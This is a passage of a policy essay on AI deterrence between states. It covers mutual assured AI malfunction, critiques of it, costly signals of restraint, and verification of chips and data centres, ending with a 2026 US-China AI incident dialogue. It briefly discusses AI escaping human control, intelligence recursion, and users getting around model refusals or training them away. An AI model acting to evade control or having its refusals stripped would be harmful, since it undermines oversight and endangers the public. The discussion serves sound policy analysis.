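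He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do in a war, because its rival's beliefs determine whether an attack looks worthwhile. He doubts that the American government could do much about those beliefs, since companies reach a larger audience and attract investment by promising dramatic results. In September 2026 the government itself raised expectations when Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

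## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If a government expects its rival to sabotage a dangerous AI project, it has a reason not to start one. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is based on this idea. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper calls the idea *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

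### The proposal of March 2025

The argument concerns a government whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. The government will therefore act before the rival finishes. It might begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this an *escalation ladder*. Escalating one step at a time gives the rival several chances to back down.

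*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. Hendrycks and Schmidt's shorter version for TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, only expects it to "become the default regime". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are vulnerable because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings, most laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply is fragile.

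Sabotage between states without shared rules would be dangerous, so the proposal includes measures to increase stability. Governments should tell each other which AI projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They should not protect their own AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a step towards war. They should also let others verify what they are doing, for example through data centre inspections or technical checks on where chips are. The simplest version of the proposal needs no treaty, but the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

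The strategy has three parts: deterrence, competitiveness, and nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI away from terrorists and other hostile groups. It partly conflicts with deterrence, because the security that stops terrorists from stealing a model also keeps out the foreign spies that MAIM would at first depend on.

People had proposed using force against dangerous AI projects before MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refers to a 2023 article in which the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and wrote that its members should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike. In his plan, force would back an agreement that states had already made, whereas in MAIM the threats come first and may lead to an agreement.

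### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM combines a prediction that states will sabotage threatening AI projects with a recommendation that they make sure they can. The prediction and the recommendation could each be right without the other. For example, Russia, which cannot compete in frontier AI, might sabotage American projects even if this made everyone less safe. Keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage might also be safer than a race, even if no government ever chose to do it.

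Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that the original paper blurred its prediction with its recommendation. A defender of MAIM who commented on their article agreed that the paper could have been clearer. According to this commenter, the prediction rests on AI being concentrated in a few large facilities today, and the recommendation is to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage as the technology changes. For example, states might agree to keep their computing power in known places even after developers had learned to train models without large data centres.

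Oscar Delaney later set the argument out more exactly. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published in December 2025, has three premises:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development to prevent this.
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

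Delaney concludes that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. Delaney also argues that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage, and that people who want a good outcome should try to bring this about. Delaney casts China as the saboteur only because the United States is ahead, and the roles could be reversed.

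Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70 per cent. The premise concerns what Beijing will believe, which may differ from what is true. Chinese intelligence will probably follow American progress closely, and a loss of control would threaten China as much as an American victory. But predicting the effects of a new technology is harder than stealing its plans. Influential people in China are also more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Chinese officials show little sign of preparing for superintelligence, so 70 per cent seems high.

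The second premise has an estimated probability of about 60 per cent. China has a strong motive for sabotage, because the commitment problem makes American promises of good behaviour hard to believe. Delaney considers an unusual remedy: American developers would instruct their AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any successor without the same rule. Washington might refuse to accept this limit. It might also not much want to use its advantage, since subduing China would divert resources from American growth and end profitable trade. Against the premise, China might fear retaliation or hope to catch up by copying. No recorded attack on a nuclear programme targeted a rival with a secure second strike, which is evidence against physical attacks but only weak evidence about covert ones.

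Delaney counts this premise as true only if sabotage delays American development by at least six months. But if Washington held back because it expected sabotage, no attack would occur, and the premise would count as false even though MAIM had succeeded. The premise makes more sense as a claim about what China would do if the United States pressed on.

Delaney also gives the third premise about 60 per cent. Delaney thinks that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI. But Americans might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Backing down might also look weak, although a president could say the slowdown was for safety.

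Multiplying the three figures gives a probability of about 25 per cent that all the premises hold. The first two premises together have a probability of 42 per cent, which leaves about 17 per cent for the most dangerous future, in which China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. The second figure also depends on the third, as Delaney notes, because China is less likely to attempt sabotage if it expects the United States to escalate. Anyone who lowers the third figure should therefore lower the second too.

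### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name invites a comparison with MAD, but the two arrangements differ in most of the ways that matter for deterrence.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What the threat should prevent** | The use of nuclear weapons | The development of superintelligence |
| **How visible the forbidden act is** | Satellites and radar detect a missile launch within minutes | Outsiders have to piece together evidence about a project |
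| **How clear the line is** | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI takes over AI research by degrees |
| **Whether the threat survives a first blow** | Yes, because hidden forces can still retaliate | It may not survive the rival's success |
| **Who pays if a state carries it out** | Both countries, with millions of lives | At first mainly the developer, but both if fighting spreads |

MAIM's rule is harder to obey than MAD's, because a state can obey MAD's and keep its weapons, but under MAIM it has to give up or delay a technology that might also cure diseases and make it richer. A government will therefore be tempted to break the rule every time its developers report progress.

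A bid for AI dominance is also much harder to detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that tracking a rival's progress is harder than MAIM assumes.

The difference in the fourth row may be the most important. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains, MAD depends on a secure second strike, which lets a government wait until it has been attacked. A government relying on MAIM has to act before its rival builds superintelligence, because the rival might then be able to block any sabotage. If it waits for better evidence, it may be unable to carry out its threat. The political scientist Michael Mazarr similarly argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side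 being able to strike first successfully, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first.

The last row partly favours MAIM. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a training run, but a threat of covert sabotage is easier to believe because sabotage would have much milder consequences for the attacker. Those milder consequences might also lead a government to use sabotage too readily.

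Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid. They say MAIM works by stopping a project in advance, so it does not depend on retaliation. It also does not require anyone to identify the saboteur, because a developer that expects to fail has a reason not to try. They add that MAIM only has to work for some years, until states can set up something more stable.

This answers part of the criticism from Wildeford and Delaney, who list seven features of MAD that MAIM lacks. Two of their points, about who launched an AI-powered attack and whether the victim could hit back, are irrelevant because MAIM is about attacks on AI projects, whoever or whatever carries them out. But any threat works better if the forbidden act is visible, the line is clear and the response is likely to succeed. The defender who commented on their article accepted that poor visibility and unreliable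 sabotage make MAIM less stable than MAD. If MAIM doesn't work like MAD, the long absence of nuclear war is not evidence that MAIM would keep the peace.

### Whether the threat would stop a determined state

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, doubted that even a believable threat would stop a state from pursuing superintelligence. A state that gives in loses its programme, which is roughly what it would lose if it carried on and a rival sabotaged the programme, so it might as well carry on.

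Suppose, for example, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state that gets it and holding back is worth 0. Let s be the chance that the rival stops the project. The table uses invented figures for the state's losses to show how high s must be before the state does better to hold back.

| What else affects the choice | The state should hold back once s exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Never |
| It loses an investment of 10 if the rival stops it | 91% |
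| It also pays 20 for protection, whether or not the rival stops it | 73% |
| It loses the 10, but the rival would match its restraint, which is worth 30 | 64% |
| It loses the 10 and suffers 200 in wider fighting if the rival stops it | 32% |

The first row shows the RAND objection. The second assumes *deterrence by denial*, in which the threat is only that the project will fail, so sabotage must almost always work. The last row adds *deterrence by punishment*, in which the state also suffers harm elsewhere. Punishment lowers the success rate that sabotage needs, but only by threatening something close to war.

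MIRI doubts that sabotage could succeed often enough to stop a rival's AI development. Developers track training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. In exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but the attacks slowed both projects without stopping either. Abecassis admits that this is a small sample. The RAND authors add, in Mazarr's later summary, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

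Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Having to spend money on protection instead of research would slow the state down, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods might steer it towards safer ones. If it ignored repeated warnings and early sabotage, other governments would have good evidence of its aims when deciding what to do next. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would continue regardless of these pressures.

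The reply is right about delay, since a few more months might help people learn to control AI, but its other points are less convincing. Money spent on protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed, so it may leave the state more willing to race. Ignoring a threat is poor evidence of aggressive aims, because a frightened government would also protect its project. Being sure that a rival is determined does not help much if war is the only remaining way to stop it.

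A larger prize makes the problem worse. If superintelligence is worth 1,000 in the example, the threshold in the last row rises from 32 to 83 per cent. In Delaney's first premise, the belief that superintelligence brings total power gives China a motive for sabotage, but the same belief gives the United States an equally strong motive to ignore the threat.

### Where to draw the line

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the *red line*, the act that would trigger a response: the threatening state's rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, the threatening state must be able to detect a crossing, and both must know where the line is. The other four are that the threatening state can carry out its threat, that it is willing to, that the threatened harm outweighs the rival's gain from crossing the line, and that the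 rival responds to incentives. Abecassis considers the red line MAIM's main weakness.

Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AIs do AI research without people. This could produce an intelligence explosion. Abecassis objects that the line comes very late, perhaps too late for a rival to notice and respond. A developer could also approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make recursion possible, would not solve this. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, and developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do.

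According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. That may give a rival enough time to respond, but the margin could be small. If the process took six months, and the rival needed three to notice and two to decide, it would have one month left to act. They also say that states could agree on earlier red lines as they see more of each other's work.

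Proponents also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Similarly, Delaney argues that although nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, the possibility probably still makes Russia more careful.

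This reply only partly succeeds. The examples show that a government can be vague about how it will respond, but in both cases everyone can see what happened, because a power cut is obvious and radar shows an aircraft. With AI, the facts might be uncertain as well as the response. The rival might not know whether the forbidden act had taken place, and might attack a project that had done nothing forbidden.

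Abecassis points out that the plan for inspections is circular. According to the original paper, the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand transparency. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an act that it cannot detect, and without transparency it may not be able to detect the act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with the spying that states already do and adding formal verification later. This solves the problem as long as spies can get into the laboratories, but it fails if developers improve their security enough to keep them out before governments agree on inspections.

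Abecassis would move the line much further back, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can watch factories and buildings more easily than research, and sabotage could do more to stop them. But such a line would also delay useful AI, and Washington would find it hard to accept because it would restrict the resource in which the United States has its clearest advantage.

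### When the saboteur has to fear retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim can deter sabotage in turn. In 2018 the first Trump administration's review of nuclear policy left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a nuclear war. The United States could also go further by promising massive retaliation, protecting its AI projects and hiding their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines and an agreed escalation ladder.

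Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of vague red lines strengthens this objection. If vague American threats have protected the power grid from cyberattack, similar threats might protect American AI. They are right that an anonymous saboteur can still deter by denial. But anonymity gives the saboteur little protection if the victim guesses who was responsible, and a victim that guesses wrong might retaliate against an innocent country. A state that wants a concession in return, such as an inspection, also has to identify itself.

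Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would see a rival's AI development as grounds for attack, as MAIM requires. Most people regard training a model as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as outrageous, so a government would need great confidence in a theory about future AI to act against that view. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ideas can change, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that spies and cyber forces need little excuse to prepare operations against a rival's technology, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as aware of the stakes as American ones.

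Ideas can change, but this one would have to change quickly. Mutual assured destruction took more than a decade to emerge after the first atomic bomb, and governments then had many years to get used to it. Agencies also prepare operations routinely, but a country's leader would have to decide to use one against a nuclear power. The reply makes widespread spying and preparation very plausible, but it is much weaker support for the claim that leaders would give the order.

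### Self-defence or coercion

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja disagree because they think a state that pursues total dominance is the coercive one, and a rival that threatens to stop it is defending itself. They suggest that pursuing such dominance could even count as an act of war, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

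The 2025 strikes on Iran were preventive, since Iran had no nuclear weapons and was not about to use any, and the legal case for preventive strikes is weak. A claim of self-defence is more persuasive against a state that has announced a bid for domination, but no state is likely to announce one. An American developer automating its research might want only to sell a better product, and an American president might see the project as protection against China. The American and Chinese governments could each sincerely call their own actions defensive, as is typical in a security dilemma.

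The RAND researchers also warned that governments might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that secrecy and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's measures would reduce the danger. They argue that without these measures, a country such as Russia might go to war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' AI.

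Hendrycks and Khoja are right that critics should not blame MAIM for every danger of a race. The policy should be judged by whether it makes war more or less likely than it would otherwise be, which is the Δp in the earlier condition for racing. Inspections and regular talks would probably make war less likely, but preparing to sabotage the other side, and telling officials that this is legitimate, could make it more likely. Governments could adopt the talks and inspections without the threats, so the benefits of talks and inspections are not an argument for threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would not accept inspections without pressure. That may be true, but they offer no case in which threats of sabotage produced an inspection agreement between nuclear powers.

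### What better defences would leave

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that frontier AI projects will probably improve their security, partly by using AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. As covert sabotage and cyberattacks became less effective, a state that still wanted to stop its rival would have to threaten more dangerous attacks, and eventually missile strikes.

Suppose that a government always launches a physical attack if covert sabotage fails, and that each physical attack has a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. If covert sabotage works 60 per cent of the time, the risk of nuclear war in each confrontation is 4 per cent. If better defences cut its success rate to 10 per cent, the risk rises to 9 per cent. If the government instead decided that a physical attack was too dangerous, MAIM would no longer deter anyone. This is why, under the proposal, states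 would avoid protecting their projects too well. That restraint would be hard to maintain, because states also have to keep out thieves, and each would gain from secretly protecting itself a little better.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that sabotage can slow frontier AI but not stop it permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving. Eventually developers might not need large data centres to go beyond today's frontier, and a threat that depends on finding a few very large ones would then stop working.

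They suggest that deterrence might make loss of control more likely. States that expect sabotage may want AI that is good at gaining power and defeating opponents, which would be dangerous if the AI later escaped control. They are unsure how much difference this would make, because governments would want AI that served their own interests anyway. They do not reject deterrence outright. A race also raises the risk of nuclear war, and they say they cannot tell which risk is greater.

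### Whether the arrangement is worth wanting

Even if sabotage is likely, governments must still decide whether to encourage an arrangement based on it. Delaney compares three futures. In one, sabotage leads to a nuclear war. In another, the threat of sabotage works, and the United States and China both slow down and share the future. In the third, China does nothing, and the United States races ahead alone.

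An example with invented numbers shows how the choice between MAIM and racing depends on the risks of nuclear war and loss of control. Suppose that an American official values a safe future dominated by the United States at 100, a safe future shared with China at 80, and both nuclear war and loss of control at 0. Suppose also that the slowdown under MAIM gives people an 80 per cent chance of learning to control superintelligence in time. If w is the chance that MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM is worth 80 × 0.8 × (1 − w), or 64 × (1 − w). If racing gives a 60 per cent chance of control, it is worth 60, and the official should prefer MAIM only if w is below about 6 per cent. If racing gives a 40 per cent chance, MAIM is better as long as w is below about 38 per cent.

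The choice therefore depends heavily on how much safer a slower pace would make AI. The example favors racing by assuming that racing alone carries no risk of war, but it also favors MAIM by assuming that the threat always leads to a slowdown unless it leads to war.

Supporters of MAIM and supporters of racing should want opposite policies. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. Supporters of racing should protect data centres, spread training across many sites and promise severe retaliation. Both groups have reason to fund research on verification and on controlling AI. Mazarr would drop the threat of sabotage and rely on reassurance and resilience, and his RAND colleague Mueller has since proposed a similar strategy with Frelinger, called "Rideout".

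### What governments have done

No government is publicly known to have adopted MAIM. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why there were still no observable threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls. Those controls fit MAIM poorly because Washington uses them to preserve its lead, not to keep both countries equally vulnerable. In his later essay, Mazarr wrote that neither government seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition rather than an approaching moment of defeat.

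Either government may have secretly prepared for sabotage, since its agencies routinely plan cyber operations against rivals. Such plans would support the prediction that states will sabotage AI, but they cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that MAIM can work only if governments already believe in it. Each would need to expect the other to see advanced AI as a threat worth attacking over, and on the public evidence neither expects this.

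## Restraint, reassurance and resilience

A government can try to remove its rivals' reason for threatening sabotage by convincing them that it will not use its AI to end their independence. A promise alone is weak evidence, because a government planning to end it would promise the same thing. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The Soviet Union would have needed those tanks to invade Western Europe, so withdrawing them was better evidence of peaceful intent than years of speeches about peace. Political scientists call such an act a *costly signal*, because a state with hostile aims would give up too much by copying it.

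### Why paying a price is not enough

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could send such signals about AI. It defines *restraint* as a decision not to threaten another state's survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. It uses the political scientist Kai Quek's scheme, which classifies signals by when they burden the state that sends them and whether that state's later conduct changes the burden.

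| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would disgrace a leader who broke it |
| **Sunk cost** | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| **Instalment cost** | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base |
| **Reducible cost** | Now, but it gets something back if it keeps its promise | Assets left with a third party |

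Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing does not know whether the American government is restrained or aggressive. A restrained government would gain nothing from dominating China, while an aggressive one would value domination at 50. Either would lose 30 if China attacked its AI programme now. To avoid the attack, the restrained government would give up as much as 30 in advance. The aggressive one would give up as much as 80, because it would also be preserving its chance to dominate. It can therefore match any irrecoverable sacrifice the restrained government is willing to make, so the sacrifice would not show Beijing which government it faces. Spreading the sacrifice over instalments fails for the same reason.

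A penalty that the United States suffers only if it turns on China works better. Once the penalty reaches 50, even the aggressive government does better to keep its word, so Beijing can be reassured without knowing which government it faces. In Patell and Guest's basic model, tying hands reassures a rival only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination.

Very powerful AI could make that gain enormous, and a penalty that looks crippling today might be trivial for a country that AI had made far richer. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift* problem. They also describe a *type shift* problem, in which intentions change. A new president may not share the last one's aims, and even the same president may want more once domination is within reach.

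Reassurance is easier when the rival is unsure what AI can do. Suppose that China would lose 30 from a preventive attack and 100 from American domination, so that it attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 30 per cent. If Beijing is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and thinks there is an even chance that Washington would use it to dominate China, it attacks. But if Beijing sees only a 60 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that the Americans would get it if so, the same even chance of its use makes the chance of domination 18 per cent, and Beijing waits. Even in the first case, the United States would only have to lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that it would use its advantage from 50 to below 30 per cent. Patell and Guest add that restraint may not have to be permanent, since a rival that expects to catch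 up needs reassurance only until it does.

Patell and Guest defend making concessions to adversaries of the United States on the grounds that the United States itself benefits from making a war less likely. They point out that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. But they recognise that an adversary could exploit efforts to reassure it by demanding commitments that go well beyond respect for its sovereignty.

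### What the United States could promise, and undo

Patell and Guest describe several measures that the United States could start on soon. They expect that none would be enough alone, but think that several together might reassure a rival.

| Measure | What it would show a rival | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks and public pledges | What current leaders say they want | Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary |
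| Rules in *model specifications*, the documents that define how a developer wants its AI to behave | The AI should refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Users can get around refusals, and anyone who holds the model can cheaply train them away |
| Chips that block dangerous abilities | AI on those chips lacks certain abilities | The technology may take several years, and permitted research could still produce new weapons |
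| Senior officials with a record of caution | Current decision-makers prefer restraint | A president can replace them, and power may change them |
| More congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes | More people would know about new AI-derived weapons | A later government could restore the secrecy, and the reform might suggest that such weapons are close |
| A larger role for Congress before any first strike | A president would find it harder to act alone | Presidents can interpret the law narrowly or act covertly |

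The last measure depends heavily on wording. The Obama administration argued that American air strikes in Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" under the law that limits a president's power to fight without Congress. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a significant armed conflict, defined as a combat operation by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An AI-enabled cyberattack might fall outside that definition, since it could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

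Government promises may also have to cover private companies. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A Pentagon pledge would therefore do little to reassure them if it left companies out.

Patell and Guest also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make domination difficult or impossible instead of just expensive. Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks from near the border did something similar by making a surprise attack harder. One idea is an *active shield*, a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Its owner would have a reason to make the sensors falsely detect an attack, and the enemy would have a reason to hide a real one. A missile that switches itself off over a rival's territory would be simpler, because it would only need to track its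 own location. Either kind of weapon would reassure a rival only if it made up a large share of the arsenal.

Another idea is to place American chips in a country that Washington does not control. American developers could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked another country. The United States might try to recapture the chips, but it would then have to surprise the host and that country at the same time. But in November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

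The United States could also install a mechanism that would shut down its own military data centres if it detected an American first strike, but a forged signal could trigger it and disable the country's defences. Patell and Guest compare this automatic penalty to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result, so even an automatic penalty needs governments willing to enforce it.

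### What inspectors see

A rival would also have to believe these limits were real. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states often cannot provide that assurance. Inspections have to reveal enough to show whether a state is complying, but the same information may help an enemy attack that state. If no level of inspection satisfies both sides, they keep arming, even though both would save money by stopping.

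Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein feared, with some reason, that UN weapons inspectors would help the Americans find him. American intelligence used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on his security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of the services' buildings. A state with nothing to hide about its weapons could still have refused inspections for this reason.

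Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state gains 20 from cheating if nobody notices and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. Inspection then deters cheating only if it has at least a 40 per cent chance of catching it. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 to the inspected state, and that each ten percentage points of that chance require inspections that expose secrets worth 3. The state will accept at most a 33 per cent chance of detection, so there is no deal. If a better inspection method exposed half as much for the same chance of detection, the state would accept up to 67 per cent, and the two sides could agree on any chance between 40 and 67 per cent.

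American and Soviet negotiators found such a method for the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based medium-range missiles. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gates, without touring the production lines. They could X-ray part of a sealed canister to tell whether the missile inside was banned.

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why some technologies make the trade-off worse. The first reason is that military and civilian uses can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, so inspectors have to look more closely. The second is that the technology can be deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy, so close inspection exposes much more than the activity the agreement restricts. Agreement is hardest when a technology presents both problems. Missile silos are easier to limit because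 they have no everyday civilian use and sit apart from the rest of the economy.

### Checking chips, data centres, models and algorithms

Frontier AI does badly on both conditions, but some of its parts are easier to check than others.

| | Can an inspector tell a banned use from a permitted one? | What would inspection expose? |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Not by looking at them, though inspectors can count them | Little if inspectors only count, much more if they monitor what the chips do |
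| **Data centres** | The building and its power supply are visible from outside, but not the work inside | Customers' data, military work and the weak points a saboteur would look for |
| **Models** | Only through tests, which can miss hidden abilities | The model itself, if inspectors get a copy |
| **Algorithms** | Hardly at all, since one idea can improve many uses | The idea, which an inspector cannot forget |

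Chips are the most promising starting point because only a few factories make the best ones. How much inspectors need to see depends on the rule. They could check a limit on how many chips each country may own just by counting, but that limit would hold back medical research as much as weapons research. A ban on one dangerous kind of training would not restrict useful work, but inspectors would have to see what the chips were being used for.

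Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to check whether developers are following rules on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would report how it had trained the model. Inspectors would then collect snapshots from a random sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to check that they matched the report. If one per cent of the declared chips had been used to break the rules, and each snapshot reliably exposed a violation, checking 300 random chips would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. But no sample of declared chips can reveal a secret data centre. To rule one out, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards and account for any already smuggled.

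*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. They include security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and information from people, including whistleblowers. Some of the hardware does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested against attack. No rival states are publicly known to have tried such a system in a working frontier data centre.

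Hardware checks may also frighten the state they are meant to reassure. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. A feature that reports a chip's location to a foreign inspector could look like a backdoor. Both governments could help design the feature and examine every part of it, but they would then have to agree on what each could see.

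Patell and Guest divide the problem into two claims that a rival would have to believe. The first is that the AI systems it knows about lack certain abilities or will refuse to use them, and the second is that there are no powerful systems it does not know about. They cite Baker and colleagues on how hard both claims are to establish. An inspection could also quickly become out of date, since retraining a model might remove the restrictions that inspectors had just confirmed.

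### The Baruch Plan and the hotline

The first attempt to control atomic energy had similar problems. In March 1946, a group of American officials and scientists concluded that inspectors alone could not police a ban on atomic weapons, because much of the work needed for atomic power was also a step towards a bomb. They proposed giving an international authority ownership or control of the dangerous work, starting with uranium mines. Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations that June. Under his plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

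The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then work out controls. Each order left one side exposed. Early inspection would have shown American planners, who had poor maps of the Soviet Union, where its important factories were. Early disarmament would have ended the American monopoly without any proof that Stalin was not building a bomb. During the negotiations, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, which did little to reassure Moscow. A UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

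Historians disagree about whether Stalin, who was determined to have his own bomb, would have accepted any plan. The dispute over who must act first would be just as hard to settle with AI. If Washington asked Beijing to open its data centres while American developers kept their lead, Chinese leaders could suspect the aim was to keep them behind. If American developers had to stop before inspections began, Washington would fear a secret Chinese programme.

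The 1963 hotline required much less, since neither Washington nor Moscow had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the two capitals had taken hours to arrive. The two governments agreed the following June to set up a teleprinter link, which opened in August. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to the ship's aid. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war.

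In 1971 the two countries also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

The AI arrangement of September 2026 is much closer to the hotline than to the Baruch Plan. According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), it began at a meeting in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other American officials proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed on 21 September that talks had taken place.

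The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that after the summit the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a separate communication channel for incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. China's account, as Lonergan quotes it, was looser, saying that the two countries "can continue" their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, which must stay under human control. CBS News reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Trump made clear that the dialogue would not extend to sharing technology, saying he was "not looking to open it up" because he thought the United States was at least a year ahead.

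Neither government said what would count as an incident (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Among the experts VOA interviewed, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent that broke into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

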